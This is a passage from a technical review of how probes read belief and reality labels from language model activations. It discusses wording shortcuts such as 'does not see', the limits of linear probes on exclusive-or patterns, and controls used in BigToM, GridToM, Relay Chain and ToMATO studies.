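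| Expression | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four positive expressions | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Forbidding fact-checking helped with every type of expression and also raised accuracy on true claims. In an earlier version of the study with nine models, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, the same instruction raised accuracy on false claims from 51% to 88%. The models can therefore confirm a false belief, and much of the original failure comes from how they interpret the question.

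However, the instruction both forbids fact-checking and reminds the model that the question concerns "the user's stated belief". The "may check" version contains the same reminder, and it raised accuracy after the positive expressions by 8.5 points even though it allowed checking, so the reminder probably accounts for some of the improvement. The further 24-point difference between "may check" and "must not check" is better evidence that fact-checking causes the errors.

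### Why negation reverses the gap

A model would produce the reversal after "seriously doubt" if it checked whether X is true and then answered whether the speaker is right. When a speaker believes a false claim, the speaker is wrong, so the model would answer no, which is an error. When a speaker doubts a false claim, the speaker is right, so the model would answer yes, which is correct even though the model answered a different question. For true claims the pattern flips, and the model would wrongly answer no when asked whether the speaker doubts them.

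The figures partly fit this account. Compared with "believe", "seriously doubt" lowered accuracy on true claims by about 35 points and raised it on false claims by about 7. The reversal therefore comes mainly from models failing to confirm doubts about true claims. Nguyen and Salim report that the gap also generally shrinks or reverses for "don't believe", "don't think" and "don't suppose". Because these expressions usually convey disbelief, a model that judges the speaker would treat them much like doubt.

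This differs slightly from the task confusion that Nguyen and Salim define. A model that answered only "Is X true?" would answer no for every false claim, whatever the verb, and the gap would stay positive under negation. The gap reverses only if the model combines the truth of the claim with the speaker's attitude to it. The results fit better with their description of the fact-checking chains of reasoning, in which the model uses the truth of the claim to decide whether the belief is correct.

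Models probably make both errors. Requiring them to fact-check lowered their accuracy on doubts about true claims from 54.4% to 43.6%, as expected if they were judging whether the speaker was right. But it also lowered their accuracy on doubts about false claims, from 69.1% to 61.2%, when judging the speaker should have raised it. In some answers, the models must have ignored the doubt and addressed only the claim, or lost track of the negative wording.

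### Hedges and stated confidence

Nguyen and Salim found that accuracy on false claims dropped suddenly as the speaker's stated confidence rose. Their five largest models scored at least 73%, and usually above 90%, on both true and false claims at every confidence level from 0% to 80%. At 100%, accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points on false claims and by less than 5 on true claims. If models checked a claim more readily the more firmly the speaker asserted it, accuracy on false claims should have fallen steadily.

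One possible reason is that "I am 100% confident" leaves no room for error, so it sounds like a claim about the world that needs checking, while "I am 80% confident" sounds like a remark about the speaker. The large gap after "am certain" fits this idea. The number may also draw the model's attention to the wording of the question. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, one of the five largest models by total parameters, confirmed only 33% of false beliefs after "believe" but at least 73% after "am 80% confident".

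The smaller models did worse. Accuracy on false claims at 80% confidence averaged 57.0% across all ten models, and each of the five largest scored at least 73%, so the other five averaged at most 41%. Researchers often probe models of about the size of those five, so they can't assume that a stated percentage below 100 is harmless.

The error also occurs with expressions of weak commitment, and "vaguely remember" had the largest gap of all. The verb may explain this. "Remember that" is normally factive, so "no" is a defensible answer to "Do I vaguely remember that X?" when X is false, although the benchmark counts it as wrong. "Vaguely" softens the verb enough that many people would still accept "yes". But "vaguely remember" differs from "believe" in factivity as well as strength, so we can't attribute its result to the hedge alone.

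Hedges also affect whether models adopt a claim themselves. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) presented 18 models with false claims in 19 forms, such as "The capital of France might be London" and "My professor believes the capital of France is London". The models then answered whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. A model counted as accepting the claim only if it answered no for Paris and yes for London. Weakly worded claims and belief reports were among the least persuasive forms, while commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive.

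That is sensible, but it means the wording of a report can change a model's answer about the world as well as about the speaker. A probe for the reality label could therefore also be sensitive to the verb, at least when the text is the model's main source for the claim.

### One false claim in four reports

Each report in the table is about the false claim that humans use only 10% of their brains. The question asks whether the speaker believes the claim, is 20% confident of it, was told it or doesn't believe it. The third column gives the results for false claims in general, and the last gives the mismatch label.

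| Report | Correct answer | Reported pattern for false claims | Does the speaker hold a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe that ..." | yes | 61.7% correct, compared with 89.2% for true claims | yes |
| "I am 20% confident that ..." | yes | at least 73% correct in the five largest models, usually above 90% | no, since the speaker thinks the claim is probably false |
| "I was told that ..." | yes | a large gap, as for evidential phrases generally | open |
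| "I don't believe that ..." | yes | about as accurate as for true claims, or more so | usually no |

The correct answer is the same in every row, but the mismatch label varies. "I was told" reports that someone made a claim to the speaker, who may have rejected it. A model therefore has to preserve what the speaker said to confirm all four reports, but it doesn't have to work out what the speaker believes.

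When the claim is true, "I believe" reports a true belief, while "I don't believe" usually reports a false one.

A mismatch probe trained only on KaBLE's "I believe" sentences could score perfectly by detecting whether the claim is false. A verb-only baseline can't reveal this because the verb never changes. A probe that relies on this shortcut would get nearly every label wrong on "I don't believe" sentences, and testing it on negated statements can expose the error. On "I was told" sentences, it would report false beliefs where the sentence attributes none.

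A probe that combined the claim with the speaker's attitude would do better, but it would need training examples in which the attitude varies. Adding examples with "don't believe" might not be enough, because the probe could learn to reverse its answer after "don't" and still fail on "seriously doubt" or "am 20% confident".

### Why the answers don't settle what a probe would find

The gaps in these experiments don't predict how well a probe would transfer from one expression to another. Nguyen and Salim, for example, placed the instruction about fact-checking after the report, the question and the answer options. These models process text from left to right, so the instruction can't change the activations at earlier tokens. A probe that reads the last word of "I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains" would receive the same input with or without the instruction. Yet forbidding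 fact-checking raised the share of false beliefs that the ten models confirmed after "believe" from 61.7% to 92.8%.

When a model wrongly answers no, its activations at the report may still contain the information needed to answer yes, so a probe there could succeed. A probe could also fail when the model correctly answers yes, because the model can copy the answer from the report whether or not it represents the belief in a form a linear probe could find. A probe that reads the final token of the prompt might give different results, since by then the model has processed the question and any instruction.

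Attention heads give each earlier token a weight when they gather information from it. Nguyen and Salim measured how much of this weight went from the final prompt token to the claim. For false claims, this weight was higher when the model went on to answer wrongly. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the ten models, after allowing for the length of the claim.

They then reduced attention from the answer tokens to the claim, without changing how the model processed the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy in confirming false beliefs from 54% to 74%. When the question was "Is it true that X?", accuracy on the same kind of claims fell only from 87% to 82%, so the model had not simply become more inclined to say yes. Attention to the claim while answering therefore contributes to the error in this model. The method barely affected eight of the other models and made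 Llama 3.2 3B slightly worse, so this attention doesn't explain the gap in general.

The evidence also comes from one benchmark with short, artificial prompts, and Nguyen and Salim didn't test frontier models. They varied the expression only in the first person, so their results don't show whether "Mary vaguely remembers" and "Mary seriously doubts" produce similar gaps. A corresponding experiment could train a probe on reports with one expression and test it on reports with another, using true and false claims under both. Each combination would need its own score, because a single average could hide that a probe is right about false claims after "believe" but wrong about them after "doubt".

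## Probes of characters' beliefs and the cues in their training texts

Most published belief probes use stories, not reports such as "I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains". The cue in these stories is usually a phrase about perception, such as "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk", rather than a verb like "thinks" or "knows". How much that phrase helps a probe depends on the label the probe predicts and on how the researchers paired stories with statements.

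### One probe for each attention head

Zhu and colleagues took their stories from BigToM, whose creators wrote causal templates and had GPT-4 fill them in. Each of the 200 templates describes a character, what they want, what they first perceive, and an event that changes the situation. In the Forward Belief task, the last sentence tells the reader whether the character perceived the event.

The researchers studied two models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. They gave each model a story and then a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", without asking a question. They trained two probes on each attention head, one for the protagonist label and one for the reality label.

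In Mistral, many heads outside the first layers predicted the reality label well. Most heads were at chance on the protagonist label, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% on the validation set. DeepSeek's heads also predicted the reality label better, though its results appear only as heat maps.

The 80% figure is probably a little high because it comes from the best of many heads. When Zhu and colleagues retrained the Mistral probes on 100 random splits of the data, the best head for the protagonist label averaged 78.3%. They also trained a four-way probe that predicts both labels at once.

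| Label | Best head | Range of the ten best heads | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 97.8% | 97.1% to 97.8% | 50% |
| Protagonist | 78.3% | 76.5% to 78.3% | 50% |
| Both at once (four classes) | 79.0% | 77.9% to 79.0% | 25% |

They tested the heads against a baseline of 75%, and all of them beat it significantly. The tests overstate the certainty somewhat, because the 100 splits reuse the same stories and so are not independent samples. 75% is a good baseline, for a reason the paper doesn't give.

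### What "does not see" can predict

The two versions of a BigToM story differ only in the last sentence. Words such as "believes" sometimes occur earlier, as when a chef named Juan buys tomatoes "which he believes are ripe", but they appear in both versions and so can't distinguish them. In the last sentence of one story, Noor either "sees" a swap or "does not see" it. In other false-belief stories, Cheng "does not notice" a power cut and Fatima "does not feel" the heat of her kiln. Because "does not" recurs with different verbs, a probe can use it as a shortcut to the mismatch label across stories.

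Zhu and colleagues report no verb-only baseline, but given the template, such a baseline would score 100% on the mismatch label and 50% on the other two.

The following analysis of the template is an inference from the published examples, not a claim by Zhu and colleagues. Let n be 1 if the story contains "does not see" and 0 otherwise, and let r be 1 if the statement is true in the story and 0 otherwise. A linear probe given only these two numbers computes a score u·n + v·r + c and answers "true" when the score is positive.

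| Ending | Statement | n | r | Protagonist label | What the score must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | 0 | 1 | true | v + c > 0 |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | 0 | 0 | false | c < 0 |
| Noor does not see the swap | almond milk | 1 | 1 | false | u + v + c < 0 |
| Noor does not see the swap | oat milk | 1 | 0 | true | u + c > 0 |

Adding the conditions for the two "true" rows gives u + v + 2c > 0, and adding those for the two "false" rows gives u + v + 2c < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. When the four rows are equally common, training with logistic regression wouldn't reach 75%, because the loss is lowest when u, v and c are all zero, which gives every item a probability of one half.

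This explains why linear probes on most heads could predict the reality label well but the protagonist label only at chance. A linear probe can fail to predict the protagonist label even when the head encodes both whether the statement is true and whether "does not see" is present.

It also makes the 78.3% stronger evidence than its small margin over 75% suggests. A rule that gets three rows right has to be perfect on one kind of story and at 50% on the other. The best head scored 80.7% on true-belief stories and 76.2% on false-belief ones. A probe that was perfect on a different kind of story in each split could produce similar averages, but its scores would vary much more than the published confidence intervals allow. Some heads therefore carry information that already combines the ending with the statement.

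The result rules out the word hypothesis for the protagonist label, since no single word in these stories predicts it. The flip hypothesis remains possible, because reversing a judgement about reality after "does not see" gives the right answer in all four rows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, interprets the probes as evidence that the model keeps the two perspectives "apart". The probing results do not establish this, because a probe could also recover both labels if the model made a single judgement and applied a reversal rule.

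### Why the four-way probe is weaker evidence

Zhu and colleagues' four-way probe can succeed without combining the two facts, even though its 79% accuracy, against 25% for guessing, looks more impressive than the protagonist probe's result. Its four classes correspond exactly to the four rows of the table, so the probe only has to recover the ending and the truth of the statement separately.

To see this, code r as +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n as +1 for "does not see" and −1 for "sees". The following scores pick the right class every time:

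- true for both Noor and reality: r − n
- false for both: −r − n
- false for Noor, true in reality: r + n
- true for Noor, false in reality: −r + n

In each row, the correct class scores 2 and the others score 0 or less. A linear probe can compute all of these scores, but no linear probe can compute the protagonist label from the same inputs. A probe could therefore reach high accuracy on four classes even if the head carries only a truth judgement and a trace of "does not".

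The distinction matters because Zhu and colleagues later used the four-way probe's direction for "true for the protagonist, false in reality" to change the models' answers. On this analysis, that direction could point towards "false in the story" and "contains 'does not'" without representing Noor's belief.

They also traced which words in the story most affected a head's activations along that direction. The influential passages included the character's desire and first actions, the event, and the phrase about perception, so the direction depends on more than "does not". But a head that stored reality and negation separately would also be sensitive to the event and the perception phrase, so the analysis doesn't show that the head combines them into a belief.

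Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks raised accuracy overall, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that some heads hold belief information in a more complex form. However, the networks had a hidden layer of 256 units, so they could compute an exclusive or themselves. Their success therefore doesn't show that the language model had already computed it. The main advantage of a linear probe on these stories is that its success does show this, because a linear probe can't compute an exclusive or.

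### Stories without "does not see"

BigToM's Backward Belief task omits the sentence about perception and ends the story with an action. Noor either opens the fridge again and reaches for the oat milk, so she must have noticed the swap, or makes the cappuccino with what is in the pitcher. Neither ending contains "see" or "not", so a probe has to use other cues.

Zhu and colleagues trained separate four-way probes for this task. The heads that did well on Forward Belief tended to do well here too, and the probes' directions were similar across the two tasks. This is some evidence that the directions don't only detect negation. But both directions point away from statements that are true in the story, which could make them similar even if they otherwise differed. A more direct test would be to train a probe on stories with "does not see" and measure its accuracy on stories that end with an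 action.

A similar comparison used ToMi, an older set of short, formulaic stories. In the paper's example, Evelyn enters a cellar and leaves it, and then Owen moves a belt from a bathtub to an envelope. The model reads the story followed by "Look for the belt in the bathtub." No sentence mentions what Evelyn saw, so a reader has to infer it from the order of events. Across Mistral's attention heads, accuracy on ToMi correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on BigToM. The probe directions for the two datasets were moderately similar, but less similar than those for different tasks within BigToM.

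The correlation between heads does not show that a probe trained on one dataset would work on another, because the researchers fitted new weights for each dataset, and a new probe can pick up a new cue, such as "exited" before the move. The result suggests that the same heads gather relevant information from both kinds of story, which is compatible with a flip rule that uses more cues than "does not see".

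### What the reality probe may be reading

The reality label also has a shortcut. In the stories used for probing, the event always changes the situation, so the statement about the new situation is always true and the one about the original situation is always false. The two statements often differ in tone. In the examples that Zhu and colleagues print, fresh flowers wilt, ripe tomatoes get crushed, a healthy coral formation suffers damage, and an oyster turns out to be empty. A classifier that labelled unpleasant statements "true" would get all of these right without using the story.

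Noor's milk is an exception, since almond milk is generally no worse than oat milk. The printed stories also may not be typical of the whole set. But results from a much smaller model make the shortcut more plausible. Bortoletto and colleagues found that probes could read the reality label with 95% accuracy from Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. In most models they tested, probes could read it from the first layers, where a model has done little of the processing needed to understand a story. A probe could already associate "wilted" with one label and "fresh" with the other at those layers.

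If this is right, calling the label a judgement about reality overstates what the probe detects. The flip hypothesis would also have a cruder version, in which the model reverses a judgement about how bad the statement sounds. Researchers could check with a statement-only baseline, a classifier given the statement but not the story. BigToM also includes control stories in which the event, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the coffee, leaves the pleasant original state true. Bortoletto and colleagues used such stories to test models' answers, and training or testing probes on them would break the link between tone and truth.

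### Size, training and altered prompts

Zhu and colleagues tested two fine-tuned models of the same size. Bortoletto and colleagues extended the experiment to 12 models from two families, Llama-2 (7 to 70 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). They trained their probes on the residual stream, the running total of activations to which each layer adds its output, rather than on separate attention heads.

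The protagonist label was again much harder to predict than the reality label. Llama-2-13B reached about 80% accuracy and Pythia-12B about 60%. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama-2's training data, which contained nearly seven times as much text. Accuracy rose with model size in both families.

Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions or to satisfy human raters also helped, mainly in smaller models. At each model's best layer, the chat version of Llama-2 beat the original by 20 points at 7 billion parameters, 11.2 points at 13 billion and 5 points at 70 billion. The paper's text gives a gain of up to 29 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, without explaining the difference. The Llama-2 curves fitted to these figures rest on three sizes each, too few to establish the shape of the trend.

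If their stories and statements cover the same four combinations as Zhu and colleagues' design, better detection of "does not" can't explain the larger models' higher scores. The reality label was almost perfectly readable at every model size, so the improvement would have to come from how well the models combine the truth of the statement with the ending. The larger models might do this by applying a reversal rule more consistently, without representing beliefs.

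In most of the models, the reality label was readable from the first layers and the protagonist label only from the intermediate ones. A reversal rule would produce this order, since a model needs a judgement before it can reverse it. Working out what Noor had perceived would also take some layers, so the order doesn't show which of the two the models did.

#### Scores below chance

In the early layers, the protagonist probes scored below 50% on held-out items. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. When they reproduced Zhu and colleagues' experiment, they found the same problem, and they report that Zhu and colleagues' code raised every score below 50% to exactly 50%. Some heads shown at chance in the published heat maps may therefore have scored below it.

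Overfitting usually lowers held-out accuracy to chance, not below it. The exclusive-or pattern could account for the rest if a random split put some versions of a story in the training set and others in the test set. Suppose a probe has memorized three of Noor's items, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

- sees the swap, almond milk: 1
- sees the swap, oat milk: 0
- does not see the swap, almond milk: 0

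Changing "almond" to "oat" lowered the label by 1, and so did changing "sees" to "does not see". A linear probe that adds the two changes predicts 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the remaining item, which means "false", but the correct label is "true". The same error occurs whichever item is missing, so a probe that had learned only about individual stories would be systematically wrong. Such a split would make the protagonist probes look worse than they are.

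#### Checks for memorization

Even a linear probe can memorize its training examples if it has enough weights. In *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, an early version of the study, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) addressed this by compressing the activations before training the probes. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept only the first 2, 10, 100 or 1,000. The probes generally kept most of their accuracy with a small number of these directions. The later version added the probes trained on shuffled labels, which scored at chance.

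Compression, like shuffling, does not rule out a probe that relies on a wording cue. A phrase that differs between the two halves of the texts could easily produce one of the directions that vary most. Bortoletto and colleagues report no verb-only baseline, so the exclusive-or design is the protagonist label's main protection against wording cues.

#### Changing the prompt

Bortoletto and colleagues also repeated the probing with four altered prompts.

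| Alteration | Example | Protagonist accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens before the statement | ten meaningless word fragments | generally lower |
| An unrelated second statement | "The water valve is closed." | lower in every Llama-2 model |
| A time reference | "In the end, Noor believes ..." | generally lower |
| The character's first belief stated in the story | "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk." | higher |

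The reality probes barely changed, dropping to about 95% with the unrelated statement. The researchers conclude that models' representations of other people's beliefs are brittle.

The unrelated statement makes the test harder because the probe reads the final token, which now belongs to the sentence about the water valve. The model's assessment of the milk must still be present at that token, after a second, irrelevant claim. A lower score may mean that it was not, though the information could still be available at the end of the first statement. The result with the time reference is more informative, because the reference should have helped. "The pitcher contains oat milk" was true for everyone at the start of the story, and "in the end" makes clear which moment matters.

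Stating Noor's first belief is the only alteration that adds a mental-state verb to the story, and it raised accuracy. The added sentence appears whether or not she sees the swap, so it doesn't reveal the mismatch label. An attentive reader could already infer the belief, since Noor had just filled the pitcher with oat milk herself, but the added sentence states it outright. Stated beliefs may be easier for a linear probe to recover. If so, scores on them would overestimate how well probes do on unstated beliefs.

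The wording of the statement may matter as well. The paper's illustration uses the bare statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", but the example prompts in its appendix read "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk". The verb is the same in every item, so it can't predict any label, but it changes what the protagonist label means. The label for a bare statement concerns Noor's view of a claim about milk, whereas adding "Noor believes" makes it a label for whether the whole sentence is true. A probe that detects true sentences of any kind could then score well without any special representation of other people's views.

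### Probes of models that watch videos

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, trained probes on two models that take video as well as text, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. They built a dataset, GridToM, of 1,296 pairs of short videos and descriptions. In each video, two coloured triangles move around a small map with three rooms. The yellow triangle watches the white one enter the red room, then goes into the green room. The white triangle then moves to the purple room. The yellow triangle sees this move if it left its door open, but not if it closed the door.

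Li and colleagues varied the maps, colours, starting positions and routes so that no room or colour predicts the answer. The descriptions are less well balanced. In the true-belief version, the yellow triangle "does not close the green door" and "can see everything happening outside the green room". In the false-belief version, it "closes the green door" and "cannot see anything". The text states what the triangle can see, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the door. Any one of these phrases predicts the mismatch label perfectly, and they report no verb-only baseline.

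The labelling of the training examples is a bigger problem. For true-belief stories, the model always received the full video, and the examples labelled "true" and "false" differed in the statement about where the white triangle is. For false-belief stories, the examples labelled "true" used video and text from the yellow triangle's perspective, with everything behind the closed door masked, while those labelled "false" used the full view. A probe can therefore tell the two labels apart in false-belief stories by detecting which video the model received, even if the model hasn't inferred anyone's belief.

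Li and colleagues' heat maps show high accuracies for many heads from the middle layers onwards. The examples also form four distinct clusters in the activations of the most sensitive heads. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models represent several perspectives, but one would also expect four clusters from two kinds of story, each with two visibly different kinds of input.

The models' answers give further reason for caution. With video and text, LLaVA-Next-Video answered 53.2% of the true-belief questions and 42.8% of the false-belief ones correctly, but it got both versions of the same story right only 0.8% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Since the correct room differs between the two versions, the model must nearly always have given the same answer whether the door was open or closed. The probes may have found information that the model didn't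 use, or they may have detected that the video was masked.

Larger models had a different problem with the descriptions. Given only the text, GPT-4o scored 100% on false beliefs and 14.2% on true ones, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% and 0%. They answered as though the yellow triangle had missed the move even when, according to the text, it could see everything. This resembles the tendency to choose the old location in stories that end with "thinks". The printed question for the descriptions asks which room the yellow triangle believes the white one "should be in". This wording may encourage models to choose the old location, but Li and colleagues didn't test alternatives.

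Researchers can check for problems of this kind, as Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling did when they removed the differences in captions and camera view.

### Explicit reports of belief

None of these probes was trained on sentences such as "Anna mistakenly believes the cup is blue". A mismatch probe trained on such sentences could rely on "mistakenly" alone. A protagonist probe could rely on the complement, "the cup is blue", because it always states what Anna believes, and the exclusive-or pattern wouldn't prevent this.

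Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied explicit reports by intervening on activations instead of training classifiers. Their texts are still a useful guide to which cues a designer can balance. A typical item reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They varied the colours and randomized the order of the two clauses, so a model can't succeed by repeating the last colour or preferring a particular one.

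The verb can't predict the colour either, since "believes" appears with every colour. A probe trained on these texts to name the colour in Anna's belief would therefore gain nothing from the verb alone. But "believes" and "in reality" do distinguish the colour in her belief from the actual one, and the opening words of the completion show which the model should supply. A probe that distinguished belief from reality at that point might only have detected "thinks" or "in fact".

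These items also can't train a mismatch probe, because the two colours always differ and so Anna is always wrong. Adding items with matching colours would supply true beliefs, but a probe could then succeed by comparing the colours. In an explicit report, the mismatch label marks whether the colours differ, so this would be a legitimate solution, though it requires no inference about what Anna knows.

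Steele and colleagues used a different template for beliefs that the model has to infer. Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and "Carol sees Anna but not Ben." The model completes "Carol thinks the cup is". Each item contains both "sees" and "not", so detecting a negation doesn't help here, although it does for the mismatch label in BigToM. Anna and Ben also act in random order. In the printed example, a reader can still get the answer by finding the name after "sees" and looking up that person's colour. This rule is closer to tracking perception than a search for "does not" is, but it would fail if the text described what Carol saw in other words, for instance by saying that she was in the room while Anna painted and outside while Ben did.

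## Tests that remove, balance or reword the cues

A probe that relies on a phrase such as "does not see" should lose accuracy when a researcher removes the phrase, uses it equally often with both labels, or states the same fact in other words. Majumdar and colleagues have run the most direct test of this kind on belief probes, but they used vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Their test therefore only partly answers whether probes of text-only models rely on such phrases.

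### Removing an ignorance clause from captions

Their images show a game called Relay Chain. Two agents hold levers that open gates, and a third, the traveller, has to pass through both gates. An agent can see only about five cells around it. In the true-belief version of a scenario, the lever is close enough to the gate for the agent holding it to see the traveller cross. The false-belief version differs only in that the lever is too far away. In 144 of the 444 scenarios, the traveller never crosses. Without those scenarios, the distance to the gate would be enough to tell whether the agent saw the crossing.

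The researchers gave each model a short clip with a statement, such as "the protagonist saw the traveller crossing", or with its negation. They trained probes to tell which statement fits. The label they call belief is closer to perception, since it records whether an agent saw something and not what the agent concluded from it. Average held-out accuracy ranged from 78.1% for LLaVA-NeXT to 94.5% for Gemma 4.

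In the false-belief scenarios, the two classes of training example also differed in ways unrelated to the label's meaning. The caption labelled "true" came with the agent's restricted view and an added clause about its ignorance, while the one labelled "false" came with a view of the whole map and no such clause. Majumdar and colleagues removed these differences in separate versions of the data, which they call arms, and trained new probes on each. They don't print the full captions, so the examples below are invented to show the changes.

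| Version | Caption labelled "true" | Caption labelled "false" | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "The operator did not see the traveller cross. The gate was out of its view." | "The operator saw the traveller cross." | restricted view for "true", whole map for "false" |
| Arm A | as in the original | "The operator saw the traveller cross. The gate was within its view." | as in the original |
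| Arm B | "The operator did not see the traveller cross." | "The operator saw the traveller cross." | whole map for both |

The paper gives no accuracy for arm A. Even a high score would have been weak evidence, because the two added clauses still differ in content and the images still differ in view, and a probe could use either difference.

Arm B is the stronger test. The best attention head's accuracy stayed within two points of the original in every model, so the probes don't need the ignorance clause or the restricted view to score well. This doesn't show that the original probes didn't use these cues, because the researchers trained new probes for arm B, and a probe trained without one cue can learn another.

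The captions in arm B still differ by a "not", if they follow the pattern of the printed example. The negative statement is correct when the agent missed the event or there was no event to see, as in 588 of the 888 cases. A detector for "not" would therefore score about 66%, below all the probes. To do better, a probe needs information that combines the statement with the images.

In Qwen2-VL, the best of 784 heads already scored 100% a quarter of the way through the game, and Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the representation forms early. But the traveller will rarely have crossed a gate by then, so the score is unlikely to reflect who saw the crossing. The head may instead have used a difference between the captions or views. Judging arm B by the best head is also lenient, because one head that still separates the classes is enough to pass.

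In a third arm, the researchers added the ignorance clause to true-belief captions without changing what the agent could see. Accuracy stayed near chance, which they take to mean that a probe can't succeed by detecting the clause. If the clause appeared with only one label, this result is surprising, because linear probes usually detect such differences easily. If it appeared with both labels, near-chance accuracy makes sense, but the clause couldn't have helped any probe, so the arm can't test their claim. The paper describes the arm too briefly to tell which design was used.

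The random-label control can't show whether a probe relies on the clause. No head scored above 56.0% on shuffled labels, but the control covers only three of the four models. Its accuracies on the unshuffled labels are also higher than those in the main results. Qwen2-VL's belief probe scores 98.1% in the control and 81.5% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### From captions to text-only stories

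Majumdar and colleagues could delete the clause about ignorance because the images still showed where the agent stood. A text-only story has no second source of evidence, so without the sentence "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk", a reader can't tell what Noor believes. Researchers who work with text therefore have to convey the same fact in another sentence, which may contain a new cue. CARD's captions also didn't vary verbs such as "knows" and "thinks", so its result doesn't apply to those verbs.

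Steele and colleagues' text-only tests show how much removing a shortcut can matter, although they measured answers instead of probe accuracy. In one test, Ben thinks a cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when the text mentioned only one colour, so that repeating it gave the right answer. When the text mentioned both colours, the model scored 28%, well below the 50% expected from choosing at random.

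Balancing a cue also helps only if researchers report the balanced conditions separately. In the task where Carol sees one of two people paint a cup, Qwen2.5-3B scored 87% overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw had acted first or last, because the model was partly repeating the most recent colour. Averaging a belief probe's results over several verbs could similarly hide a dependence on the verb.

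### Counting the words that predict an answer

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training on it. *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) did this for four theory-of-mind and social-reasoning benchmarks. ToMATO itself consists of conversations between two language models playing characters. Each character writes down a private thought before speaking, and the multiple-choice questions are about what the character was thinking.

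For each word in the answer options, the researchers tested whether it appeared in correct options more or less often than chance would predict. Suppose a word appears in n options, of which a share p̂ are correct, and a share p₀ of all options are correct. The usual z-statistic for such a comparison is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

The z-score is the difference, in standard errors, between the proportion of a word's options that are correct and the proportion expected by chance, p₀. With four options per question, p₀ is 0.25. A word that appears in 100 options, 35 of them correct, has a z of about 2.3. Shinoda and colleagues counted a word as biased if its z was at least 1.96 or at most −1.96. The biased words made up 1.16% of the vocabulary in ToMATO, 3.34% in Social-IQa, 4.49% in FANToM and 6.04% in ToMBench.

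These percentages are hard to compare. A common word with no real connection to the answer would cross the threshold about 5% of the time, and a rare word might be unable to cross it. With four options, a word that never appears in a correct option needs at least 12 appearances to reach −1.96. A benchmark with many rare words will therefore have a low percentage even if its common words predict the answers.

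The share of biased words is also a poor guide to how much a classifier could gain from them. Of the 1,000 invented belief reports introduced earlier, 44% describe false beliefs. With the mismatch label, z is about 16 for "mistakenly believes", 6.4 for "thinks" and −17.7 for "knows". Those few expressions would be a tiny fraction of a 3,000-word vocabulary, yet a verb-only baseline scores 84%. An audit of a belief dataset should therefore report the z-statistic of each mental-state verb and the number of items containing it, along with the baseline's accuracy.

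Single-word counts also miss cues that depend on combinations of words. In Noor's four items, "not" has a z of zero for the protagonist label, yet a flip rule based on "does not see" gets every item right. Shinoda and colleagues' audit covers correct and incorrect answers, not belief labels, so its percentages don't measure how well words predict whether a belief is true.

Their method of building answer options is more directly useful for belief probes. They prompted each character to begin every thought in a conversation with the same words, such as "I know" or "I think that he/she knows", and took the wrong options from the character's other thoughts in that conversation. The right and wrong options open with the same mental-state verb, so the verb can't give the answer away. Some overlap in wording remained, and a baseline that picks the option sharing the most words with the question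 scored 36.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. On false-belief questions about knowledge, the baseline scored 46.3%, compared with 27.8% for Llama 3 8B.

### When truth probes meet new wording

Researchers have tested probes for the truth of plain statements more thoroughly than belief probes. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements such as "The giant anteater is a fish" as true or false from a model's activations. The classifier failed when Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into such statements. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann concluded the classifier had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not outside them.

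Bürger and colleagues explain the failure with two directions in the space of activations. They approximate the activations for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average for the statement's topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

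| Statement | τ | p | Position relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India | 1 | 1 | t_G + t_P |
| Bhopal is in France | −1 | 1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Bhopal is not in France | 1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Bhopal is not in India | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can separate the first two rows along t_G + t_P. Its scores for the last two rows are then |t_G|² − |t_P|² and the negative of that number. If the two directions are equally long, both scores are zero and the probe can't separate the statements. If t_P is longer, the probe misclassifies both.

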